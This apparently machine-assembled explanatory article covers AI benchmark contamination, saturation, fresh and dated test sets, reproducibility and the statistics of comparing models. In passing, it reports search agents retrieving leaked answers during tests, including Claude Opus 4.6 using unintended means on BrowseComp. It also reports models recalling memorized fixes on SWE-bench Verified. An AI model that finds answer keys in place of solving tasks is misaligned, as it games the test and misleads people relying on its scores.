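# Testing AI models on fresh inputs: contamination, reproducibility and comparing models

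## What fixed and fresh tests are, and what each promises

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. Developers use benchmarks to compare their models with rivals' models, and researchers, buyers and governments treat the scores as evidence of what a model can do. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, are lists of questions that somebody wrote once and published. Other tests change because their makers collect new questions every few months, generate them with a program, take them from users, or have a tester write them in response to the model.

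### How a benchmark produces a score

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, describe an ordinary benchmark as D = (X, Y, S), where X is the set of inputs, Y is the set of expected outputs, and S is a scoring function that compares the model's outputs with Y. An item is one input together with the rule for scoring its answer. For an arithmetic item, the rule may just check the final number. For a programming item, it may run the submitted code through automatic checks. An essay needs a judge, either a person or another language model.

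A test score is usually an average, so a model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two quantities, or estimands, that this score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly these 200 questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions of which they are a sample. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because a different 200 questions would have given a different average. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Readers usually want to know generalized accuracy, since few people care about 200 particular questions for their own sake.

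### Why a fixed test makes comparison easy

A fixed test uses the same items in every evaluation. If two models answer the same 200 questions, neither can score higher just by getting easier questions. A developer can also run a new model on the same items two years later and compare its score with the earlier ones.

This works only if the rest of the procedure is also the same, which it often isn't. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In eight of them, the developers reran the competing models under one setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, so a difference in scores may come from the models, the evaluation procedures, or both. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,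 a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. It is less strict about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do.

The items in a fixed test can also change. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. The audit found 28 defects in the tasks, 12 of which appeared after release because software that the tasks depend on had changed. Repairing the test barely altered the order of 19 agents (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order), but individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and some agents moved three places. A lead of a few points can therefore depend on which version of the test somebody ran. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents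 that operate a desktop computer, instructs users to compare results only within one official release. Fixes to its tasks go into a new release, and the old one stays unchanged.

### Contamination

Contamination is overlap between the test items and the material a model trained on or can look up. It raises the score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates this with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Contamination in AI models is also hard to check because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data.

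The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy, where the same item is in both the training data and the test data. The other basic form is a reworded copy. Chen and colleagues give the example of a test item that asks for a Python function to check whether a number is prime, when the training data holds the same request without the opening line "You are a helpful code assistant for Python." They note a debate over whether rewording counts as contamination, since a model that solves a rephrased problem may be reasoning rather than recalling. Angulo and colleagues settle this by counting an exposure as direct contamination, whatever the wording, if keeping the test secret would have prevented it.

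Rewording can go much further than an added line. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) look for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples with the same logical core as a test item, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. One test item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained another function that does the same job with a different method and variable names, so a search for matching strings would not connect the two.

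They searched Olmo 3's public training data and found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for about 76% of the CodeForces items (competition programming problems). No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. To test the effect on scores, they then trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points, whether the copies were exact or reworded, and it rose as much on the half the model had not seen. When they mixed in reworded copies at their estimated rate for real training data, 4 in 10,000, accuracy on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

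The effect varies a lot between tests. On MBPP, reworded copies added only 2 points on the items they copied and 7 on the others. The MuSR gain may also have been a real improvement in reasoning. Accuracy on a related control test stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test, so a modest improvement might not have shown.

Contamination can also happen during the test, when an agent finds the answer on the web or in a file left in the test environment. An evaluator can keep a fixed test hidden. For example, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, runs volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment. This protects the items from copying as long as they stay secret, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

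### Saturation

A test can become less useful without any leak, because models get better. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the best models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest level anyone can expect on the test. If the best models score alike but well below that level, the test has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may make the scores differ again. The definition does not depend on human-level performance, because models can exceed the human score and still differ from each other.

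The saturation index measures this using R, the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. The index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The formula treats a test of n items as if it had only √n, so that very large tests do not dominate. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88% on a 400-item test, the index is about 0.84 (high saturation) with 20 effective items, but about 0.03 (low) with all 400. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full item counts for their 60 benchmarks, the order from least to most saturated stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.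 The ordering is thus better supported than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The index also uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so it is not enough by itself to distinguish saturation from stagnation.

A saturated test no longer helps anyone choose between the best models, but saturation isn't always a fault. If the test was good, saturation may mean that models can now do the task.

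### Dynamic benchmarks and three ways to hand out questions

New questions are the obvious response to both problems. Chen and colleagues define a dynamic benchmark as a pair (D, T), where D is a seed set with the same three parts as before (inputs, expected outputs, scoring function) and T is a transformation. The test set at time t is

Dₜ = Tₜ(D), for t = 1, 2, …, N,

and N may be infinite. Suppose the seed is a school arithmetic problem about Anna's 12 apples. T can replace the name and the number and recompute the answer, and each new value of t gives another problem of the same type. The seed may also be empty, in which case T creates the whole set from scratch. That case takes in tests like LiveCodeBench, whose makers keep collecting new problems from programming competitions.

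Under this definition, a test is fresh if its items are new, however the answers are judged. Changing only the judge does not address the problem of leaked questions. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) distinguishes between tests that keep the same questions but use a language model to rate the answers, and tests that change the questions. It also describes Chatbot Arena, where users both write the prompts and rate the responses.

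Nor does the formula settle which model receives which items, and for comparison this matters as much as freshness. There are three designs. In a fixed test every model gets the same old items. With a shared fresh set, every model in the comparison gets the same new items. With separate inputs, each model gets its own. Here are two invented models and four questions at a time:

| Design | Model A | Model B | Possible reasons for the gap, besides ability and chance |
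|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Q1–Q4, 3 right | Q1–Q4, 2 right | One model trained on a leaked question |
| Shared fresh set | Q5–Q8, 2 right | Q5–Q8, 2 right | No gap |
| Separate inputs | Q9–Q12, 3 right | Q13–Q16, 2 right | One model got easier questions |

On the fixed test, A leads because only A solved Q3. Anyone can compare the two answers to Q3, but if Q3 was in A's training data, the lead is no evidence that A is better. On the shared fresh set, whose questions neither model has seen, the models tie. The tie could mean that A's earlier lead came from a leak, or that Q5 to Q8 happen to suit B, and four questions are far too few to tell which.

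With separate inputs, A leads again, but the two models have no questions in common. If all eight questions were a random sample from one large pool, a longer test would reduce the effect of luck. It would not help if the questions depended on the model. On Dynabench, an early platform of this kind, people write questions to make a particular model fail, so they may write harder questions for a stronger model.

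Scores on a shared fresh set are hard to compare over time, because a model that scores higher on a later version may be better or may have had easier tasks. *RealClawBench* (2026) builds tasks from logs of real sessions between developers and the OpenClaw agent. When applied to a later batch of logs, the same selection procedure kept a similar share of the material at the stage where a task needs a workable scoring rule (14.6%, against 12.9% before). But the mix of tasks had shifted slightly, and the paper calls the later stream "comparable but not identical". It proposes fixed releases for ranking models and later versions for tracking what users ask for.

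### Three senses of reproducibility

People who call a test result reproducible can mean different things. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for getting consistent results in a new study that collects its own data. These definitions don't fit language models well. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) points out that repeating a study of a commercial model often meets neither of two similar definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery, because the model may have changed since the original study. For tests of AI models, it helps to distinguish between a rerun, a replication and an audit.

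A rerun puts the same items to the same model again and should give the same score. Fixed tests are made for this, and a fresh set allows it too if its makers keep the items. Even so, the scores rarely match exactly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from word choice, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes software that logs versions, settings and data for tests with AI judges, but lists two things outside its developers' control, which are graphics-chip computations that can differ between runs and hosted models that change.

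In a replication, testers repeat the whole procedure with new items and look for a statistically similar score. The more items they use, the closer the scores should be. If a model's true success rate is 70%, two independent sets of 100 questions will often give scores several points apart, and a difference of up to about 13 points is within the usual 95% range. A replication is better evidence of generalized accuracy than a rerun, which repeats anything peculiar about the original questions, including any leaks.

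An audit checks a published result against its records, without running the model again. The evaluator must have kept the inputs, the model's outputs and the judge's decisions, along with the model version, provider, code and settings. An audit is possible even if each test item was used only once and the provider has since withdrawn the model. It can show that the score follows from the answers, but not that another set of questions would have produced a similar score. Evaluators do not yet keep these records in a uniform way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

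### Reuse against freshness

Reusing a test item lets testers compare models and track changes between years, but each use gives the item another chance to leak. An item used only once cannot have leaked beforehand, provided it is really new and not a reworded old question. It supports less comparison, because no earlier model has answered it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that scores from a refreshed test need to be explicitly linked to the old scores before anybody can read a trend from them. One way to link them is to keep some questions, called anchor items, in several versions of the test, though this exposes those questions again.

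*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of agents that repair software, recommends fixed tests for comparing methods under a stable protocol and dynamic tests for the latest models, where contamination is the main worry. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because finding out whether this month's model is better than last year's requires questions that neither model has seen and a score that means the same for both.

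## How far fresh inputs cure contamination and saturation

Fresh inputs help more with contamination than with saturation. A question written last week cannot be in the training data of a model released last year, but it may still be so easy that every leading model answers it correctly. Fresh inputs don't fully prevent contamination either, because they block only some of the ways test items reach a model.

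### Routes from the test to the model

Developers train language models on text crawled from the web, which includes benchmarks. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, point out that a crawler may collect a benchmark's own files, or a blog post or worked solution that repeats a question. They searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and found both a good part of the wording and the correct answer for 13.8% of them. This figure measures how exposed the questions are, not whether any particular model trained on them. A fresh input can't be contaminated this way until its makers publish it and a later crawl collects it.

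After this general training, developers fine-tune a model on smaller sets of worked examples, which may include reworded benchmark questions. No reworded copy of a fresh question can exist yet, but developers can still prepare the model for that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as malpractice, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

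Suppose a developer expects buyers to look at school arithmetic scores and adds a million arithmetic problems to the training data. The model will do better on next month's arithmetic problems too. If the estimand is skill at school arithmetic, the higher score is correct. If readers take the score as a sign of general reasoning, it overstates the ability of whichever model practised more, and new questions of the same type don't correct this. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on reworded copies of half a test also raised accuracy on the other half, which is a borderline case between a correct score and an overstated one.

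Developers can also tune against a public benchmark without training on its questions. They build several variants of a model, run each on the benchmark and keep the one that scores best. If 20 variants all have a true success rate of 70%, the standard error of each score on 200 questions is about 3 points. The best of the 20 would score about 76% if their scores varied independently, but variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller. On a new set of questions, the chosen variant's expected score is 70% again. A fresh set therefore removes this gain, as long as developers can't test on it repeatedly before they choose a variant.

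Finally, a model that can search the web may find answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this on six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could follow step by step. The agent retrieved both the question and its answer in 24% of cases on MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, and in about 1% on the newer MedXpertQA. Its accuracy on MedMCQA was about 98% for questions with a leaked answer, and 84% where the search results included a suspicious site but the agent retrieved neither the question nor the answer.

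The effect on whole scores is smaller and harder to measure. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on 149 expert-written questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without a suspicious site in the search results (20.8%). But the agent found a leaked answer for only 3 of the 149, so copying can account for at most 2 points. The rest may be a difference in difficulty between the two groups.

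An agent may also find a leaked answer that it did not need. Anthropic flagged 11 cases where its model Claude Opus 4.6 had used unintended means to solve questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered 8 correctly, and its BrowseComp score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A fresh question has no published answer key for an agent to find, but its answer may still be online if the test's makers took the question from a public source, such as a competition that posts solutions on the day it ends.

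### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a bug report and the project's code, and it passes if its changes satisfy automatic tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after software engineers filtered out faulty tasks from an earlier version. Developers came to routinely report scores on it when they announced new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and asked other developers to do the same.

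OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details that could only have come from their training. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did this when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the results show that the models had been trained on some tasks but not how much this raised their scores.

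The other reason is that many of the tasks were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed the remaining tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

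That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set. A model that fixed every bug properly but could not guess unstated requirements might therefore stop at around 84%, not far above the best score at the time. (This is only a rough ceiling, since OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible".)

Contamination and faulty tests also make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements the task doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning the model identified roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

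New bug reports would have stopped the models from recalling fixes, but collecting tasks in the same way would still have produced tests that are too narrow or too wide. OpenAI recommended an existing alternative, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer and milder signs of contamination under the same probing. No model reproduced an original fix in full.

### How much newer models gain from contamination

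*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the effect on SWE-bench Verified with a two-stage method that removes the tasks each model has probably seen.

The first stage checks whether a model trained on a given project. BenchChecker picks snippets that recur in the project's code and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. It shows the model the start of each snippet and counts how often the model supplies the word. If there are n snippets and k hits, and P₀ is the chance of a hit on code the model has never seen, the probability of doing at least this well without having seen the project is

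p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

A small p is evidence that the project was in the training data. In the second stage, a task counts as contaminated if its fix is still in the last public version of the project before the model's training cutoff.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three open models whose training data they could inspect. It told contaminated tasks from clean ones with an AUC of around 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then applied it to the October 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, using the best submission for each of 15 models. They report that the relative drop in the share of tasks solved shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model.

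Those figures are for two models, GPT-4 and Doubao-Seed. The other five models from 2025 lost between 8.7% and 14.7%. A relative drop looks large when the original score is low, so the table, which covers six of the 15 models, also gives the drop in percentage points. The clean tasks include a larger share that would take an engineer more than an hour, so the last column adjusts for difficulty. It compares each model's score on the clean tasks with the score it would get if it kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty.

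| Model and release | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Relative drop | Drop in points | Drop in points, same difficulty mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 15.6 | 12.7 |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.6 |
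| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.3 |

Measured in percentage points, the drop is larger for the two 2024 models than for GPT-4, and then shrinks. With the same mix of difficulty, Doubao-Seed loses 1.6 points, which is well within chance for 174 clean tasks (the standard error is about 3 points). So the improvement from 2024 to 2025 looks real, but "from 42.5% to 5.2%" suggests a steadier improvement than there was.

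The newer models had not escaped exposure, since BenchChecker still classified about two thirds of the tasks as contaminated for them. The likelier explanation is that a strong model can fix most of these bugs without having seen the answer, so having seen it helps less. Exposure also doesn't guarantee success. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that the top ten submissions all failed even though the fix was probably in the training data. In 16 of those, the models had changed the wrong part of the code.

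The trend is also uncertain because maintainers keep rewriting code, and BenchChecker counts a task as clean once its fix has disappeared from the latest version. The number of clean tasks rises from about 130 for models released in spring 2024 to as many as 174 for those released in 2025. A 2025 model that also trained on older copies of the code may have seen the fixes for some of the additional tasks. If so, its true gain from contamination is larger than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BenchChecker can miss contamination in this way and estimate that it does so for about 3% of tasks in Python benchmarks, but they measured this against a training set from 2023.

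### Scores and rankings

Someone choosing between two models may not mind if contamination raises both scores by 10 points. The order is wrong only if the weaker model gained more than the stronger one by a margin larger than the true difference between them. Leading models are often just a few points apart, so a small difference in exposure to the test questions can be enough to reverse their order, while models 20 points apart will usually stay in order.

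The best-known early evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. Years of tuning against the old test sets had apparently not moved worse models ahead of better ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores to slightly harder images in the new sets, so a drop on fresh items does not by itself prove contamination.

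A few years later, results for language models varied more from model to model. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write GSM1k, 1,205 new problems that matched the older GSM8K test in features such as the number of solution steps. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. Ranking models by their GSM8K scores would have placed some of the weaker ones too high.

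In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings, rather than accuracies, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Besides the agreement between existing datasets, he cites ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

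Hardt does not think this stability carries over to language models. The ImageNet models had all trained on the same data, but today's developers each choose their own, and outsiders don't know what is in it. In Hardt's words, a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test." Many language benchmarks also combine scores from a wide range of tasks into one ranking. On some of them, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones, and new questions don't prevent this. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable."

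The *BenchChecker* results fit the optimistic part of this argument better than the pessimistic part. Removing contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified lowers the scores of all 15 models but swaps only one adjacent pair in the ranking, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The top ten submissions also keep their order, apart from ties. Since all these models had trained on the same popular projects, their exposure was probably similar.

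On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark with 128 Java tasks in this analysis, the order does change. One agent based on OpenAI's o1 model moves from joint fourth to second, and another from seventh to fourth. But o1 was scored on 71 clean tasks and most of the other models on 58, because the clean set depends on each model's training cutoff. The agent now in second place also leads the one in third by less than a single task adds to a score. The change in order is therefore weak evidence that contamination had distorted the old one.

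Agents that search the web provide a stronger case. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first tests how many BrowseComp questions models can answer with their search tools switched off, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. Turning search on raised MiniMax M2.5's score from 44.5% to 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 20.4% to 69.8%. MiniMax was still slightly ahead, even though searching had helped DeepSeek far more (49.4 points, compared with 28.5).

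*LiveBrowseComp* has 335 new questions whose answers depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predicted their new ones. A change in order is unsurprising when the drops differ by as much as 15 points.

We can't attribute all of this to leaked questions. A model can also answer an old question from general knowledge without having seen the question, and *LiveBrowseComp* was built to exclude that too. Human searchers needed about the same effort on both tests, which suggests that the new questions are not much harder for people. They may still be harder for search agents, for instance because fewer pages discuss an obscure recent event. Reddy and Karmakar report that a version of MMLU rebuilt under strict rules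 against contamination also produced lower scores and ranked the models differently.

Fresh questions are thus most likely to change a ranking when the models differ in what they have seen or already know. They don't correct for differences in how much the models have practised the type of task. To correct for those, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tune each model on the same examples for a benchmark before testing it, and find that rankings from different benchmarks then agree better. But the method requires permission to fine-tune every model, which many developers do not give. It also measures how well a model could perform after practice rather than how well it performs as released, so a buyer who plans to use the model as released may prefer the uncorrected score.

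### Why new questions can be saturated from the start

Fresh inputs help much less with saturation than with contamination. Models that have learned school arithmetic will solve new problems about as well as old ones, as the leading models did on GSM1k. Replacing GSM8K with GSM1k would have reduced contamination but would not have helped tell those models apart.

Akhtar and colleagues examined whether 14 properties of their 60 benchmarks were associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but when they analysed the properties together, age and the number of test items were the two most consistent predictors. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index treats the same gap between models as stronger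 evidence of a difference when the test has more items.

Hiding the test data made no visible difference to saturation. That fits with saturation coming mainly from better models rather than leaks, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. Free-form questions did not take longer to saturate than multiple-choice questions either.

Benchmarks assembled by experts seemed to last longer. They were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, had stayed useful for years. But the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues say that age still confounds the comparison. A plausible explanation is that experts can write harder questions, and that this difficulty makes the benchmarks last longer.

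Akhtar and colleagues also recommend renewing benchmarks regularly. They base this on a few benchmarks that have lasted well, not on a statistical comparison of renewed and fixed tests, so their data do not establish how much renewal delays saturation.

### How difficult an item should be

A test item is most informative about a model that passes it half the time. The tester learns almost nothing from a pass or failure that was nearly certain.

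A simple model from educational testing makes this exact. Let θ be a model's ability and b an item's difficulty, and suppose that the chance of passing is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When ability increases slightly, p increases at the rate dp/dθ = p(1 − p). The result of one attempt is a pass or a fail, and its variance is also p(1 − p). The statistical information that the item gives about θ is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

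I = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475, so a tester needs about five times as many items to measure ability equally well. At p = 0.99 it takes about 25 times as many.

The best items are also those with the most random results, because they separate the models by more than enough to make up for the noise. Suppose two models differ in ability by 0.5 on this scale, and each gets 400 items. If the weaker one passes 50% of the items, the stronger one passes about 62%, a gap of 3.5 standard errors. If the items are so easy that the weaker one passes 95%, the stronger one passes about 97%, a gap of only 1.4 standard errors. The tester could not then be confident that the stronger model was better, even if the questions were new.

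The best item difficulty differs by model, so a test of both weak and strong models needs items of varying difficulty. The formula also assumes that a model with very little ability almost always fails. But such a model can pass a four-option multiple-choice item a quarter of the time by guessing. Guessing makes passes less informative and moves the best success rate somewhat above one half.

Makers of a new test therefore have to aim for a level of difficulty as well as novelty. *LiveBrowseComp* had three annotators try each question and dropped the question if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. But what people find hard is only a rough guide to what models find hard. A more direct method is to run current models on the candidate questions and keep those they fail.

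That method has a drawback, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified shows, because models also fail faulty items. Suppose that 5% of new items are faulty and nobody can pass them. If a model passes 90% of the sound items, about a third of its failures will be on faulty ones. If a better model passes 97% of the sound items, that share is nearly two thirds. As models improve, a larger share of the seemingly hard questions will turn out to be faulty, and each usable new item will need more checking by hand.

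## Questions collected after a model's training data ends

A model's training cutoff is the date on which its training data ends. Testers can make fresh inputs from the exam problems, bug reports, scientific papers and news articles that people keep publishing after that date for other reasons.

### How a dated test works

Benchmark makers choose a source that keeps publishing new material with dates, discard everything from before the models' training cutoff, and turn the rest into test questions. They check the questions, run the models on them, and later retire them as newer models' training data extends past the questions' dates. The amount of work depends on the source. A programming contest supplies problems that a program can score, while a medical case report first has to be rewritten as questions.

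Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, did this with case reports that medical journals published in the first half of 2025. They sampled 2,150 reports across 72 groups of diseases. OpenAI's o3 model turned each report into a short multiple-choice exam that follows one patient from the first examination to later treatment. Automatic checks removed 281 of these cases, and a review by 239 physicians removed another 47. A final sample, balanced across diseases, has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions. Every January and July the makers replace the whole set and rerun the existing models on the new one, so LiveClin is a shared fresh set. (o3 also finished near the top of the results, and it may have had an advantage on questions it wrote.)

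### LiveBench's renewal rules

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces its questions gradually. The 2024 test has 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, which cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. A program scores every answer. Some tasks are harder versions of old benchmark tasks, and others use recent material. In one of these, a program inserts typing errors into the abstract of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else.

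The makers plan to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole set changes in roughly six months. They replace the oldest tasks and those that are currently easiest for models. They withhold new questions for a month, which keeps about a sixth of the test private at any time. The first two updates were slower, with one adding 90 questions and the other replacing 132.

Withholding protects only the newest questions. The others are public and are protected by the time it takes to prepare a model. According to Wang and colleagues, a model is usually released six to eight months after its training data is collected. By then, most of the LiveBench questions in that data will have been removed from the test. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on last month's public questions could still gain an advantage on much of the set.

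Replacing the easiest tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also lowers scores even when the models haven't changed. Suppose a model scores 90%, 60% and 60% on three reasoning tasks, an average of 70%. If the test's makers replace the first task with one on which the model scores 45%, its average falls to 55%. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has fixed tasks and scoring rules, so models can be compared within that release.

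New tasks can also be faulty. In June 2024 LiveBench withdrew a reasoning task called `house_traversal` because ambiguous parsing of the answers had produced misleading results.

*Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes LiveBench 2.0, a very different version of the test, run by Abacus AI. Five of its seven parts test agents on long tasks, coding, browser use, research and design. The other two are shorter sets on reasoning and data analysis. Abacus AI refreshes the questions with every release. In the November table, Gemini 4 Neon leads with 87.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tie for second with 84.9%.

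In 2024, White and colleagues aimed for tasks on which the top models succeed 30 to 70% of the time, and the best overall score was 64.7%. By the formula p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate, an item that a model passes 87.4% of the time gives about half as much information about the model's ability as one it passes 64.7% of the time. So the test has become easy for the best models despite regular renewal.

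### Dated windows in coding and mathematics

LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, keeps a growing archive instead of one current set. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, every problem carries the date of its contest, so evaluators can restrict a test to problems published after a model's cutoff or release.

Researchers can also use the dates to look for contamination. White and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, the LiveCodeBench paper and a study by Roberts and colleagues, for the finding that models score much lower on CodeForces problems released after their training cutoffs. That drop alone could mean the later problems were harder. But Roberts and colleagues also found that, among problems released before the cutoff, models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, where programmers share code. This suggests memorization, although the most widely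 copied problems may also be easier.

An archive like this is useful only while somebody keeps adding to it. As of July 2026, LiveCodeBench's latest public release has 1,055 problems, dated from May 2023 to April 2025, so it has no clean problems for a model whose training data runs past April 2025. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, now lists LiveCodeBench and the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, as legacy evaluations on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

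SWE-rebench applies the same idea to software repair. Readers of its leaderboard can choose a date range for the tasks, and the site highlights a model's result in red if the range includes tasks from before the model's release. The release date is a safer limit than the training cutoff because it is public and always later.

Small gaps on such a leaderboard are weak evidence that one model is better than another. In its notes for December 2025, SWE-rebench reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview "slightly outperformed" the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview, by 57.6% to 56.5%. Even with 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between two independent scores at this level would be about 3 points.

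In mathematics, MathArena tests models on recent competitions. LiveMathematicianBench tests them on multiple-choice questions written each month about theorems in new preprints, and reports accuracy by month as well as overall.

### Why a later model needs a later window

Suppose Model A's training data ends in December 2025, and it scores 70% on problems from January to April 2026. Model B's data ends in June 2026, and it scores 74% on problems from July to October. Neither model has trained on its own test questions, so contamination doesn't inflate either score. But the models answered different problems, and B's lead could come from an easier set.

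The tester can fix this by running A again on the problems from July to October, provided that A is still available. For any group of models, the shared clean window starts at the latest cutoff in the group. If the source produces r problems a month, the number of usable problems at time t is

n = r × (t − latest cutoff).

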